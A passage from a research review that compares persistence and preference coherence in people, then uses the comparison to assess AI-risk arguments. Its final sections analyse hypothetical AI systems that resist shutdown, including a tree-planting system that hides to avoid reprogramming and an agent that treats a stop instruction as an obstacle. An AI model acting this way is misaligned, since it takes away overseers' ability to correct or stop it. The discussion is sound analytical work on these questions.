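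The two shopping studies also give different estimates of how inconsistent people are. Chen and colleagues report an average supermarket CCEI of 0.946, which suggests only minor waste, while Crawford and Pless estimate that households waste almost half of their day-to-day budget. The studies used different measures, but the level of detail probably matters too. Chen and colleagues combined each month's purchases into total amounts of meat and vegetables, whereas Crawford and Pless looked at individual products on individual days. A single coherence score for a person would therefore mean little without a description of the choices used to calculate it.

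### Do people with self-control keep to their plans?

Lottery and grocery choices can show whether people's choices fit together, but not whether people carry out their plans. *The Conceptual Foundations of Self-Control and its Link to Impulsivity and Attention* (Cobb-Clark, Silva-Goncalves and colleagues, 2026) tested this second property, called dynamic consistency, in 443 Australian adults over four weekly online sessions. Participants filled in the Brief Self-Control Scale and a Big Five questionnaire, then did a deliberately dull task. They watched a number on a screen fall at irregular intervals and typed in its current value whenever the program prompted them. The program occasionally offered them a break with funny videos. Taking one cost them about 8 cents a minute in lost earnings.

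In the second week, participants decided how to divide extra work between the third and fourth weeks. In the third week, just before starting, they faced the same decisions again. If someone had assigned 30 minutes to the third week but reduced this to 20 when the day came, the researchers counted the shift of work into the future as present bias. They used a similar procedure for payments.

People who reported more self-control were hardly better at keeping to their plans. Scores on the self-control questionnaire correlated at −0.04 with present bias about work and −0.05 with present bias about money, and neither correlation differed reliably from zero.

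The experiment also recorded how long people worked before their first break. The researchers treat this time as a measure of attention, but it is also a simple measure of persistence that doesn't rely on a questionnaire. Among the 400 participants with usable data, it correlated at −0.02 with present bias about work and 0.02 with present bias about money. With this many people, measured correlations so close to zero make a true one stronger than about 0.12 unlikely, although noise in the measures could hide a larger link. The experiment therefore found no evidence that people who kept at the dull task longer were more likely to stick to the plan they had made a week earlier.

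People with higher self-control scores were, however, slightly more likely to prefer working under a rule that allowed only one break (a correlation of 0.10). Of the 443 participants, 200 preferred this rule and were willing to do extra work to get it. This fits the idea that self-control partly consists of arranging to avoid temptation, as McClennen's sophisticated planner does. People can do this even if their preferences change from week to week.

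Conscientiousness was linked somewhat more closely to consistent choices than self-control was. More conscientious participants showed less present bias about money and were more likely to choose the one-break rule. But the researchers don't report the same link for present bias about work, where the temptation was probably stronger. They also compared many traits with many measures, so one or two links could have appeared by chance.

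The study may also underestimate the links because the least persistent people were probably missing from the results. Completing four sessions on schedule takes some persistence, and only 443 of the 819 people who took part in the first session finished all four. Those who dropped out described themselves as more impulsive. The researchers gave more weight to participants who resembled the dropouts, but this can't fully make up for their absence.

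### When gritty people persist at a loss

Experiments suggest that grit can make people's choices worse. Gale Lucas and colleagues (2015), in *When the going gets tough*, gave people sets of word puzzles to solve in a limited time. Grittier people spent longer on individual puzzles, at the risk of not finishing the set. In a game they were losing, grittier people also tried harder and were less willing to quit, even when staying could cost them money.

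Staying can still be coherent. The grittier players felt more positive about the game and had higher expectations of it, which partly explained why they stayed. Someone who overestimates her chances can maximize expected utility given her beliefs and still lose money. She may also dislike quitting, as Ruth might with her failing product, so the decision alone doesn't show that she reasoned badly.

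Larbi Alaoui and Christian Fons-Rosen (2021) avoided part of this problem in *Know when to fold'em* by judging players against their own earlier plans rather than an outsider's view of what is worth the money. They had people plan in advance how far they would go in a game of chance, then compared the plan with what the players did. Grittier people were more likely to play on and lose more than they had planned.

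In a game of chance, a run of losses gives no information about the next round, so the players had little reason to revise their plans. A player might discover that she enjoys the game more than she expected, but otherwise continuing looks like a failure of dynamic consistency. The result also fits what the grit questionnaire measures, since "Setbacks don't discourage me" describes a quality that is good when writing a dissertation but bad when playing roulette. Most long projects lie between these extremes, because their setbacks give some information about the chance of success. The experiment therefore shows only that grit can conflict with keeping to a plan, not that gritty people break their plans in general.

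### Which links has nobody tested?

None of these researchers gave people a grit questionnaire and then checked whether the same people had transitive preferences or made budget choices that fitted a utility function. Chen and colleagues came closest, with about two questions on conscientiousness. The most repeatable finding, that people with higher cognitive ability make fewer mistakes, is about a different trait.

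The choices in these studies also involved small prizes, a few minutes of dull work, or meat and vegetables. People who persist for decades may be no more consistent than others about such things, because their goals don't depend on them, just as Marta's goal didn't depend on her circular ranking of clocks. Researchers could test this better by asking people to compare their own major goals, in pairs and on several occasions, and then following them for years to see whether those with circular or shifting rankings were more likely to give up. Until someone does this, we can't tell much from the weak links found so far about whether coherence among a person's most important goals helps her persist.

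## Which of the two predicts achievement, wealth and power?

Persistence and coherent preferences could each help people succeed, even if the two rarely go together. Persistent people get slightly better grades and are more likely to finish demanding training. In one large Dutch study, people who chose more consistently lived in wealthier households. There is much less evidence about power over other people. Conscientious people are somewhat more likely to become leaders, but apparently nobody has tested whether people with coherent preferences are too.

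### How strongly does grit predict performance?

The psychologists Marcus Credé, Michael Tynan and Peter Harms combined 88 samples, totalling 66,807 people, in *Much ado about grit* (2017). They found a correlation of about 0.18 between grit and performance. If both follow a bell curve, about 56 in 100 people with above-average grit also perform above average, compared with 50 if there were no link.

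Duckworth's own figure was hardly larger. In the original *Grit* paper, grit explained an average of 4% of the variation in success, equivalent to a correlation of 0.2. Its measures of success included adults' level of education, grades at an Ivy League university and rankings in the National Spelling Bee.

An experiment that raised people's grit could show whether grit causes success. Credé and colleagues expect programmes designed to raise grit to have only weak effects. According to WNYC's *MacArthur 'Genius' Angela Duckworth Responds To A New Critique Of Grit*, Duckworth replied that some had worked, particularly those that encourage a growth mindset (the belief that abilities can improve) and teach study techniques such as deliberate practice. But a student who learns to study better may get better grades without becoming grittier.

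Perseverance of effort, one half of the grit questionnaire, predicts performance significantly better than the other half, consistency of interests. Among equally conscientious students, those who scored one standard deviation higher on perseverance did about 0.25 standard deviations better academically, according to the summary of Credé's results in *Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale*. The figure was −0.05 for consistency of interests and −0.02 for the whole questionnaire. Iowa State University (2016), where Credé works, reported that perseverance alone predicted high-school grades better than the full grit score did.

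Consistency of interests is closer to goal stability, while perseverance is closer to goal persistence. The results suggest that hard work helps students more than wanting the same thing year after year. However, grades are a poor test of stable goals, because the school sets most of the goals. A pupil who gives up stamp collecting for chess still has to sit the same exams. Changing direction may do more harm in a career, where a violinist who takes up law at 30 has to start again. Consistent interests may also have mixed effects. In one study of Austrian entrepreneurs, those with more consistent interests ran less innovative firms but rated their firms as slightly more successful.

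Good grades might also lead students to describe themselves as hard-working. Two studies that followed schoolchildren in Finland and China reduce this worry. *Putting the Goal Back into Grit* reports that grit, and especially perseverance, predicted the children's later achievement even after the researchers controlled for earlier achievement and for conscientiousness or self-control.

Results from working life are less consistent. Grittier sales representatives were more likely to still be in their jobs six months later, but a large Japanese study found no link between grit and income. In a comparison of 19 countries, grit predicted income in only a minority of them once the researchers allowed for cognitive ability and education. Lechner, Danner and Rammstedt did find that grittier German employees had higher incomes, more prestigious jobs and greater job satisfaction, even among people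 of similar cognitive ability and background. But these employees described themselves when their careers were already under way, and people who have been promoted several times may find it easier to say that setbacks don't discourage them.

### Who finishes training at West Point?

The US Military Academy at West Point offers a cleaner test, because cadets fill in the grit questionnaire before their training begins. In Duckworth's 2007 paper, which included two classes of 1,218 and 1,308 cadets, grittier cadets were more likely to stay. *Cognitive and noncognitive predictors of success* (Duckworth, Quirk and colleagues, 2019) extended the research to 11,258 cadets. They came from nine classes that entered over a decade, according to Penn Almanac's *Predicting Success*.

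Cognitive ability best predicted academic and military grades. Grit and other non-cognitive attributes better predicted who would complete the initial training and who would graduate four years later.

Finishing a course is close to what "persistence" means, so this result is better evidence that the questionnaire measures persistence than it is for any claim about talent or success. The difference grit makes may also be small. Suppose 3 in 100 cadets drop out of initial training. Even if an unusually gritty cadet had half that risk, her chance of finishing would rise only from 97% to 98.5%.

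Selection makes the results harder to interpret. Before training, cadets with higher cognitive ability had lower grit scores on average. It would be a mistake to infer that clever people in general lack grit, because admission can produce such a pattern by itself. Suppose 100 people apply, and each of these four groups contains 25 of them:

| | Strong exam results | Weak exam results |
|---|---|---|
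| High grit | admitted | admitted |
| Low grit | admitted | rejected |

Among applicants, grit and exam results are unrelated. But if the academy admits everyone with high grit, strong exam results or both, only half of the admitted cadets with strong results have high grit, while all of those with weak results do. Something similar could happen at any employer or university that lets one strength make up for another.

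Selection could also hide part of grit's effect. Getting into West Point takes a long application and a lot of preparation, so the least persistent people probably never get in. If everyone in a group is fairly persistent, differences in persistence can't explain much of the variation in their outcomes. But grit may matter more during gruelling military training than in an ordinary job, so the academy's results could overstate its importance elsewhere.

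### Does childhood self-control predict adult wealth?

*A gradient of childhood self-control predicts health, wealth, and public safety* (Moffitt, Arseneault and colleagues, 2011) followed about 1,000 children born in Dunedin, New Zealand, from birth to age 32. In the latest round, 96% of study members still living took part, according to a Duke University fact sheet (2011).

Parents, teachers, observers and the children themselves reported on the children's self-control. The reports covered problems such as acting before thinking, restlessness, difficulty waiting for a turn and "lacks persistence in reaching goals". The measure therefore combined self-control with persistence, and nobody can tell from the total score which mattered more.

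Children with less self-control grew up to have more trouble managing money and credit, worse health and more criminal convictions. These differences remained among people of similar IQ and family background. They also appeared across the whole range, so even children with above-average self-control did less well than those with the most. Some of the harm came through what the researchers call mistakes in adolescence, such as starting to smoke or leaving school without a qualification. One such mistake can limit a person's options for years, which may be how small differences in self-control grow into large differences in wealth.

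Family background is an alternative explanation, because calm and prosperous parents may raise children who have both more self-control and more money. The researchers therefore also studied about 500 pairs of non-identical British twins. The twin with less self-control at the age of five was more likely to smoke, do badly at school and behave antisocially at 12. Twins grow up in the same home, so their parents' income can't explain the difference between them. But non-identical twins differ genetically, and the comparison ended too early to measure their wealth as adults.

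*The Dunedin Multidisciplinary Health and Development Study*, a later overview, ranked childhood self-control above IQ and social class as a predictor of adult health, wealth and several other outcomes. Such rankings depend partly on how well researchers measure each predictor, and reports from many people over several years contain less noise than a single test.

*Predicting mid-life capital formation with pre-school delay of gratification* covers 113 people who took Mischel's marshmallow test as preschoolers and reported their net worth, income and other financial outcomes in their late forties. How long they had waited for a treat had an average correlation of only 0.02 with 11 such outcomes. An index that combined this waiting time with questionnaires on self-regulation from ages 17, 27 and 37 had an average correlation of 0.19. The index contained 86 responses per person, whereas the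 marshmallow test was a single task. But it also included answers from adulthood, when people's finances could already have affected how they saw themselves.

A correlation of 0.19 is almost the same as the one between grit and performance. Persistence and self-control seem to help people, but other factors explain most of the difference between rich and poor people, or between good and bad students.

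### Are people who choose consistently richer?

The main evidence on coherence comes from an experiment by Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), reported in *Who Is (More) Rational?*. The 1,182 participants were adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each made 25 choices online, dividing points between two accounts at changing exchange rates, much as participants did in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. They were paid for one choice, picked at random, at 25 cents a point.

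The participants scored an average of 0.881 on the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), where 1 is perfect consistency. Berkeley students and staff averaged 0.954 in an earlier laboratory version, even though they made 50 choices and so had more opportunities to contradict themselves. After adjusting for other characteristics, the researchers found that Dutch participants on low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points lower than those on high incomes, and that those over 65 scored 5.1 points lower than those under 35.

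They then compared the wealth of 517 households with the CCEI of whoever managed each household's finances. Among households with similar income, education, occupation and family structure, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 18% more wealth. Other versions of the analysis gave figures between 15 and 19%, the same range that Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) report in the published article.

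For a household with 93,000 euros, the median among those with wealth data, 18% is about 17,000 euros. That is a useful sum, but the middle half of households ranged from 10,800 to 242,100 euros, so consistency accounts for only a small part of the differences in wealth. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error running from roughly 3% to 33%.

Choi and colleagues tried several other ways to predict wealth:

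| Measure | Extra wealth for a higher score | Reliably different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 18% per standard deviation | yes (*p* = 0.017) |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | about 9% per standard deviation | no |
| Few random choices in another experiment | 17% per standard deviation | borderline (*p* = 0.057) |
| Reasoning test with three questions | about 12% per correct answer | borderline (*p* = 0.094) |

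The reasoning test asks, for example, how much a ball costs if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer is 5 cents, though most people first think of 10. Accounting for scores on this test somewhat weakened the link between the CCEI and wealth, so part of that link may reflect general reasoning ability.

Adding conscientiousness, by contrast, barely changed the result for the CCEI, so consistent people were not richer merely because they were more diligent. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that conscientiousness and the CCEI are almost unrelated.

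The study doesn't show that coherence matters twice as much for wealth as conscientiousness does, even though the estimates are 18% and 9%. The 9% estimate isn't reliably different from zero, so it isn't reliably different from 18% either, since 18 is no further from 9 than zero is.

The comparison may also understate the effect of persistence on wealth. If one sister works hard enough to become a surgeon while the other drops out of medical school, much of the surgeon's extra wealth comes from her education and salary. An analysis that compares only people with the same education and salary leaves that wealth out, even though persistence produced it. The same could be true of consistency, but there is more evidence that persistence leads to qualifications. The 9% is therefore at best an estimate of what conscientious people do with their money once they have earned it.

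### What can a high CCEI miss?

People who always put every point in the same account get a perfect CCEI of 1, even though this is often clearly a worse choice. Only 29 of the 1,182 Dutch participants almost always did this, so they can't have affected the average much. But many others made a milder form of the same mistake by putting more points in the more expensive account.

Choi and colleagues designed a stricter score to catch these mistakes. For each real choice, they added an imaginary one with the two accounts swapped. Someone who always picks the left account then appears to pick left in half of the choices and right in the other half, even when that side is more expensive, so her choices contradict each other. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

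The stricter score did not improve the prediction of wealth once the researchers accounted for a person's ordinary CCEI, even though it should be the better guide to good decisions. They suspect that it is a noisier measure of the same ability. Alternatively, the experiment may measure something only loosely related to financial skill, such as willingness to concentrate on a dull online task. The researchers also considered response times, but this did not change the result.

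### Why might consistent people have more wealth?

Housing accounts for part of the link between consistency and wealth. People whose CCEI was one standard deviation higher were 4.7 percentage points more likely to own their home, and they kept less of their wealth in bank accounts. Dutch tax rules were unusually generous to homeowners, who could deduct all their mortgage interest and paid very little tax on the benefit of living in their own property. Consistent people may have been better at recognizing that buying a home was a good deal. The same ability might have made them less money in a country that taxed houses like other investments, so the 18% figure may depend partly on Dutch tax rules.

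Inheritance could also produce a link. A woman whose parents leave her a house is wealthier than her salary alone would make her, and they may also have given her a better education than other people with the same qualifications had. Choi and colleagues controlled for income in several earlier years, but not for inheritance.

Causation could also run from wealth to consistency. People with savings and shares have more practice dividing money between risky options, and practice raised scores in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

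A randomized trial in Malawi shows that circumstances can make people more consistent. The economist Hyuncheol Bryant Kim and three colleagues paid a year's school fees and a small allowance, worth about $70 in all, for girls in randomly chosen secondary-school classes. Four years later, they gave the girls choices about risk and about earlier and later payments. Among girls who had been in ninth grade at the start, those who received the money scored 3.3 percentage points higher for consistency in choices about risk, and 3.1 points higher in choices about time, than those who had not, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi*. Changes in preferences, cognitive ability and personality explained only about a third of the improvement.

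The tenth graders' scores and school results didn't improve. This makes it more likely that schooling, rather than the money itself, improved the ninth graders' choices. Either way, the trial shows how a family's money could lead to both more consistent choices and higher earnings, without the consistency causing the earnings.

More schooling doesn't always have this effect. In 1972, England raised the minimum school-leaving age from 15 to 16 for people born after 1 September 1957. Banks, Carvalho and Perez-Arce (2019), in *Education, Decision Making, and Economic Rationality*, tested 2,700 people born within three years of that date. The reform had raised people's qualifications and incomes, but it had no detectable effect on the quality of their choices. Perhaps they earned more without becoming detectably more consistent because employers reward certificates.

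### Do preferences matter as well as their consistency?

Choice experiments can also measure what people want, and the results sometimes predict what they later do in life. *Economic preferences predict higher-education choices* (Epper, Fehr and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,132 Danes aged 18 and 19 who were about to apply for higher education. In each of 16 choices, the students divided money between an earlier date and a later one, and earned interest on whatever they left until later. Students who saved more went on to apply for longer degrees and for degrees that lead to faster-growing salaries. Students who were more cautious in a similar test of risk chose subjects whose graduates rarely have very low earnings.

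Patience predicted the length of the degree about a quarter as well as school grades did. Tuition in Denmark is free and every student can get a grant, so differences in what families could pay are unlikely to explain the result.

Patience is distinct from both persistence and coherence. An impatient student who takes a short course may choose coherently and work hard but still probably end up with a lower salary than a patient classmate. Researchers who ignore what people want may mistake a difference in goals for a difference in the ability to reach them.

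### Who gains power over other people?

Power over others is the ability to change what they do or what happens to them, for instance by hiring them, commanding them or passing laws that bind them. It is distinct from wealth and grades. A retired dentist with two million euros may have power over nobody, while a government minister with a modest salary and poor school grades can close a hospital.

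Studies of leadership come closer to measuring power. In *Personality and Leadership* (2002), Timothy Judge and three colleagues combined results from 73 samples. Conscientiousness correlated at 0.28 with leadership, slightly less than extraversion did (0.31). Conscientiousness predicted who became a leader (0.33) better than it predicted who led well (0.16). In a later meta-analysis (2011), D. Scott DeRue and colleagues found that leaders' behaviour explained more of their effectiveness than their traits did.

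The overall correlation for conscientiousness is higher than the one between grit and performance, though Judge and colleagues corrected theirs for measurement error, and this correction makes correlations larger. In many studies of this kind, researchers also ask the members of a group who they think its leader is. A student whom four classmates see as a leader for an afternoon has some influence over them, but far less power than someone who runs an army or a bank.

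In *People with disagreeable personalities...* (2020), Cameron Anderson and colleagues measured students' personalities before their careers began and how much power they had at work about 14 years later. Selfish, combative and manipulative people had gained no more power than others, while extraverts had gained more. Disagreeable people behaved more dominantly, which helped them gain power, but they were also less generous, which hurt them about as much.

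The study concerns disagreeableness, so it doesn't show whether persistent people gain power. But because the researchers measured personality first, any power the students gained later could not have shaped their answers. A test of whether coherence leads to power would also need to measure coherence first.

The experiments on future elites provide only the first half of such a test. In *The development gap in economic rationality of future elites*, Cappelen, Kariv and colleagues (2023) gave elite students in the United States and Africa choices about risk. Most students in both groups chose fairly consistently, but the Americans' consistency scores were substantially higher. This gap was much smaller than the gap on a standard test of cognitive ability, which the students were not paid for. *Is there a development gap in rationality?* (2014), an earlier version, says that the African students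 came from the University of Dar es Salaam in Tanzania and that many students in both groups were likely to have outsized influence later.

Good scores among elite students could mean that coherence helps people get into top universities, that universities teach it, or that coherence and admission both depend on good schools and prosperous parents. None of the students had notable power yet, and the researchers did not follow them to see whether the most consistent ones gained it. The gap between the two countries is even weaker evidence about individuals. An American graduate may have more influence abroad than a Tanzanian one simply because the United States is richer and has a larger army.

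Luck makes it hard to learn from people who already have power. Suppose that out of 1,000 founders, 800 are persistent and have a 3% chance of building a large company, while 200 give up easily and have a 1% chance. On average, 24 persistent founders and 2 of the others would succeed. A journalist who interviewed all the winners would find that 92% of them were persistent and might recommend persistence as the secret of success, but she would not meet the 776 persistent founders who failed. Persistence triples a founder's chances in this example, but luck decides which of the persistent founders build large companies.

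Institutions can make traits matter even less. A monarch can inherit power, and soldiers obey a new general because of his rank, whether or not he tends to finish what he starts.

Power may also make people more persistent. In *Power and Goal Pursuit* (2007), the psychologist Ana Guinote randomly assigned people to a powerful or powerless role or state of mind. Those in the powerful condition decided on a course of action faster, started sooner and persisted longer when they ran into difficulties. Because the assignment was random, their personalities can't explain the difference.

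Briefly feeling powerful in a laboratory is a poor substitute for holding power for years, and psychologists have struggled to replicate some related effects of feeling powerful. But real power also has practical advantages that experiments leave out. A director can have an assistant clear her diary for a month so she can finish a project, while her employees have to drop their projects whenever she changes her mind. If we then measured everyone's persistence, the director would probably score higher, even if she was no more persistent than her employees when she joined the company.

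## Which arguments about AI risk need coherence, and which need persistence?

Writers on AI risk often use the word "coherent" when they make or dispute these four predictions:

- Nobody will be able to exploit advanced AI by trading with it in circles.
- Advanced AI will seek resources and protect its goals.
- AI that is skilled at long tasks will tend to push past obstacles.
- If an AI system has a wrong aim, its copies will share that aim across many situations, so the harm will add up.

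The prediction about exploitation depends on something close to preference coherence, and the one about obstacles depends on persistence. Seeking resources requires a goal that more resources would serve. Harm adds up only if many errors have effects in the same direction. Evidence that people are inconsistent can therefore count against one of these predictions without affecting the others.

### Nobody will be able to exploit it

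The usual argument for this prediction is that developers will remove wasteful behaviour from their systems. *Agency and Coherence* makes a similar argument from evolution. It describes hypothetical replicators, simple things that copy themselves and change their surroundings by reflex. Some have coherent reflexes, meaning they never "double back" on earlier changes, so they reach any given situation more reliably than those that go round in circles. If that situation helps them survive, selection favours them. Once coherent replicators are common, the incoherent ones face more selection pressure, because other agents can profit from exploiting them, whereas lifeless surroundings harm them only by chance.

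"Coherent" has a slightly different meaning in the evolutionary story than in the axioms, because the story is partly about reaching goals, which the axioms don't require. An animal that lies under a bush until it starves never doubles back, and its preferences may be transitive, but selection eliminates it because it doesn't reach food. An animal that wastes 5% of its energy walking in loops but always finds food may do well.

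The prediction itself requires much less. A system is safe from money pumps if its preferences have no cycles among the things others can trade with it, or if it notices a cycle and stops trading. As Thornley argued, it doesn't need complete preferences. It doesn't need persistence either, since a program that buys and sells shares within a second and has no long-term projects could be impossible to exploit.

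### It will seek resources and protect its goals

Steve Omohundro gave this prediction its best-known form. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) listed four "natural drives" of systems that improve themselves: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so a system can have a drive in this sense without feeling an urge.

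Omohundro expects systems that already seek goals to become coherent. He reasons that they will try to improve themselves, which will lead them to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. His talk *The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009) gives the example of a chess-playing machine that we also want to play checkers. Before each action, the machine must decide how much each game matters, and a utility function records the answer.

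A worked case shows which property matters. Suppose a system wants as many trees as possible and can plant 100 a day. With eight days left, it learns of a 20% chance that a technician will reprogram it to paint fences. It could avoid this by hiding for a day.

| | Expected number of trees |
|---|---|
| Hide for one day, then plant for seven | 700 |
| Keep working and accept the risk | 0.8 × 800 = 640 |
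| Hide for two days, then plant for six | 600 |

The system hides if one day is enough, but not if it would take two days. It judges the technician's plan by the number of trees planted, and a fence-painter plants none, so it doesn't need to value its own goal. The same reasoning would lead it to get a second shovel if that let it plant faster.

Suppose that it also prefers oaks to beeches, beeches to ash trees, and ash trees to oaks. A nursery could charge it for swapping seedlings in a circle, but it would still prefer 700 trees to 640, so it would still hide. Proving that its preferences violate transitivity would therefore not show whether it resists reprogramming.

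A perfectly coherent system may have no reason to resist being changed. If its utility function counts only the trees it plants today, becoming a fence-painter tomorrow doesn't lower its utility. If its utility function rewards obeying the technician, it will help her make the change. This is why Bales thinks we can predict nothing about a system from the mere fact that it maximizes expected utility, and why Shah's twitching robot is not a threat. Omohundro's argument depends mostly on the system's goals, which have to concern the state of the world, extend into the future and be easier to achieve with more resources.

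Goal protection also differs from persistence. The tree-planter hides because of one comparison, and might give up if the first hiding place were locked. Getting resources on a large scale would take more persistence, since other people usually want them too.

### It will push past obstacles

Soares's argument about long tasks directly concerns persistence. He expects a machine that succeeds at them to be "a robust generalist wrench-remover", where a wrench is anything that spoils its plans. *Resources for Chapter 3*, a page on the website for his and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the behaviour he calls "wanting" as "staying focused, targeted, and driven". This kind of wanting doesn't require transitive preferences.

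Persistence requires more than repeated effort. *The Road to Wanting* describes an experiment that the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1915. A digger wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to check for problems. While one wasp was inside, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away. She came out, dragged it back to the entrance and went in to check again. He repeated this forty times, and each time she did the same. In another colony of the same species, a wasp stopped checking after two or three rounds and pulled the cricket straight in.

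The first wasp would score as more persistent on a laboratory test that measured only how long the wasps kept going. Soares and Yudkowsky would say that the second behaves more as though she wants the cricket in the burrow, because she changes her method to pursue the same goal. They make the same point about a thermostat set to turn on the heater below 70 degrees, which will run it forever if the thermometer is stuck at 67. They predict persistence combined with adaptability, and *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* treats the two as separate abilities.

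The argument is persuasive on this point because long tasks involve many obstacles that a fixed list of steps can't handle. A driver who has only memorized a list of turns is stuck when a road closes, while one who has learned the map can find another route.

The worrying part of Soares's argument is its next two steps. He claims that a system's target need not be the one its developers trained it on. Early humans seemed from outside to be maximizing their number of descendants, but the invention of birth control showed that they had been pursuing other things, such as good meals and friends who admired them. Soares says he offers even less argument for this claim than for his first. He then concludes that such a system would treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle.

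Whether a persistent agent would resist being stopped depends on its target. Suppose an AI agent booking a trip to Lisbon has got past a website crash, a sold-out hotel and a rejected credit card when the user tells it to stop. If its target is "get this person to Lisbon", the message is another obstacle to get past. But an agent whose target is "do what this person currently wants" would treat the message as an instruction, and it can be just as persistent about cancelling the hotel.

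A reviewer of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* argued that an AI system could want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, and that integrity could take priority whenever the two conflict, as it does in many people. The reviewer also suggested that developers might design the system's desire to finish the project so that turning against them never looked attractive, or keep people involved in each decision instead of building fully independent systems. The reviewer considered these solutions challenging but possible in principle. Skill at long tasks therefore supports the prediction that AI will get around obstacles, but predicting that it will see its users as obstacles requires a further argument.

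### Its copies will share a wrong aim

A company can run many copies of the same AI model, and if the model has a wrong aim, every copy might have it. Sohl-Dickstein describes the usual story about dangerous AI as one in which a superintelligent machine that disobeys us is "reliably taking actions in pursuit of some other goal". He calls this a failure of bias, but he predicts that variance will be larger than bias, so the machine's failures will be random and serve no consistent goal. Hägele and colleagues later drew a similar conclusion from tests of AI models, and they expect that AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents".

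"Coherent" now means that errors resemble one another. This matters because similar errors add up, while independent ones partly cancel out. For example, if copies of a model make bank transfers that average 1 euro too high, and each transfer also has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 100 euros, then over enough transfers the total excess will typically be larger than the total random error.

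| Number of transfers | Total steady error | Typical total random error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 euro | 100 euros |
| 10,000 | 10,000 euros | 10,000 euros |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 euros | 100,000 euros |

The steady error of 1 euro per transfer grows in proportion to the number of transfers, while the random error of 100 euros per transfer grows in proportion to the square root of that number. After a million transfers, the customers have paid about a million euros too much, give or take 100,000. Yet this model's error incoherence is 100² / (1² + 100²), or 99.99%, which makes it almost a pure hot mess by that measure. A high incoherence score on single attempts therefore doesn't show that a shared aim is harmless at scale.

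Random errors can also be worse than the table suggests. Overpayments and underpayments cancel out, but running a nuclear plant well afterwards doesn't undo a meltdown. The calculation assumes that the copies make their mistakes independently. If a thousand copies read the same misleading news report and all sell the same shares, the harm adds up even though none of them has a wrong aim.

The prediction requires an aim, or at least an error, to stay the same across copies and situations. Neither transitive preferences nor persistence guarantees this. A system could have a consistent ranking within each conversation but a different ranking in the next, and a thousand copies could each persistently pursue a different goal and get in one another's way.

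### Are smarter things less coherent?

Sohl-Dickstein's survey is the best-known attempt to test whether intelligence and coherence go together. He recruited 14 scientists he knew, all of whom had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, which produced 60 entities in all. Five people then ranked the 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. (One of the five had also supplied the list of organisms.)

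To avoid steering the answers, he didn't tell the scientists his hypothesis, shuffled the starting order for each of them, and asked nobody to rank both intelligence and coherence. In the averaged rankings, smarter entities were less coherent among living creatures, among institutions and among machine learning models. Comparisons between these groups are harder to interpret. At least one scientist ranked every institution as more intelligent than every individual person because institutions are made of people.

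The scientists largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. The trend was larger than the statistical error, but Sohl-Dickstein admits that the disagreement "should make us suspicious of exactly what we are measuring".

His question is a likely cause, because it treated a fixed utility function, self-consistent goals and the absence of self-undermining behaviour as one thing. A short rule explains nearly everything Fabre's wasp did, but she defeated her own purpose forty times. A scientist who focused on the utility function would therefore rank her above a person with many unrelated hobbies, while one who focused on self-undermining would rank her below.

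The question also isn't directly about persistence. An institution that has pursued a single project for a century could still get a low rank because its departments want different things.

The choice of entities may also have created part of the trend. A commenter pointed out that people tend to list notable institutions, and an institution can become notable by being intelligent or by being coherent. Institutions that are neither get left out, so the two qualities can look opposed even if they are unrelated. The same can happen with grit and exam results if an academy admits students for either one. This explanation works less well for plants and animals, which don't need to be intelligent or coherent to be listed.

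The people on the list are the most relevant to the argument from human inconsistency, but they provide little evidence. The scientist who named them was uncomfortable suggesting anyone unusually stupid, so their intelligence ranged only from about average upwards. A reader who looked at these people separately thought they did little to support the hypothesis.

Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and its results suggestive. He would like better measures, such as the share of an organization's staff time or money that goes to things other than its mission. By that measure, a charity that spends 30% of its staff time on office politics has an incoherence of 0.3. This would be more objective than a ranking, but it would measure waste. A wasteful charity can still have transitive preferences and persist in its mission.

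He also thinks the trend might break down. Sufficiently intelligent entities might examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent, and people may already do this when they found organizations with a mission. He would take it as a warning sign if intelligence and coherence began to rise together in AI systems.

### Would incoherence make a powerful system harmless?

Even if the survey is right that smarter things are less coherent, they could still be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. Critics have made the same point against him.

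For example, an entity with a capability of 10 that applies 90% of it coherently has an effective capability of 9. One with a capability of 1,000 that applies only 30% has an effective capability of 300. A system with ten times the capability of another is more effective unless it is at most a tenth as coherent. The survey can't show whether coherence falls that fast, because it only ranked entities by how coherent people consider them, and a ranking doesn't show whether the gap between two entities is 1% or 90%.

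Selection would also affect the AI systems themselves. Customers pay for finished work, so developers have a reason to drop a capable system that keeps undermining its own efforts. The systems that remain would tend to be both capable and coherent enough to use their capabilities.

The writer known as Gwern attacked another step of the argument, arguing that a stronger agent can harm a weaker one on purpose, by accident or without noticing. For example, people kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain, whether or not the amoebas are more coherent than the people. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* considers this a sufficient refutation of Sohl-Dickstein's post.

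A person who cleans the kitchen thoroughly on Saturday and then forgets about it for a month still kills a great many amoebas, so incoherence doesn't make a powerful system safe. Sohl-Dickstein doesn't quite claim that it does, since he expects incoherent AI to cause harm on the scale of industrial accidents or misinformation. But he also concludes that we should worry less about human extinction, which follows only if the harm stays small as power grows, and the amoeba example shows that it doesn't have to.

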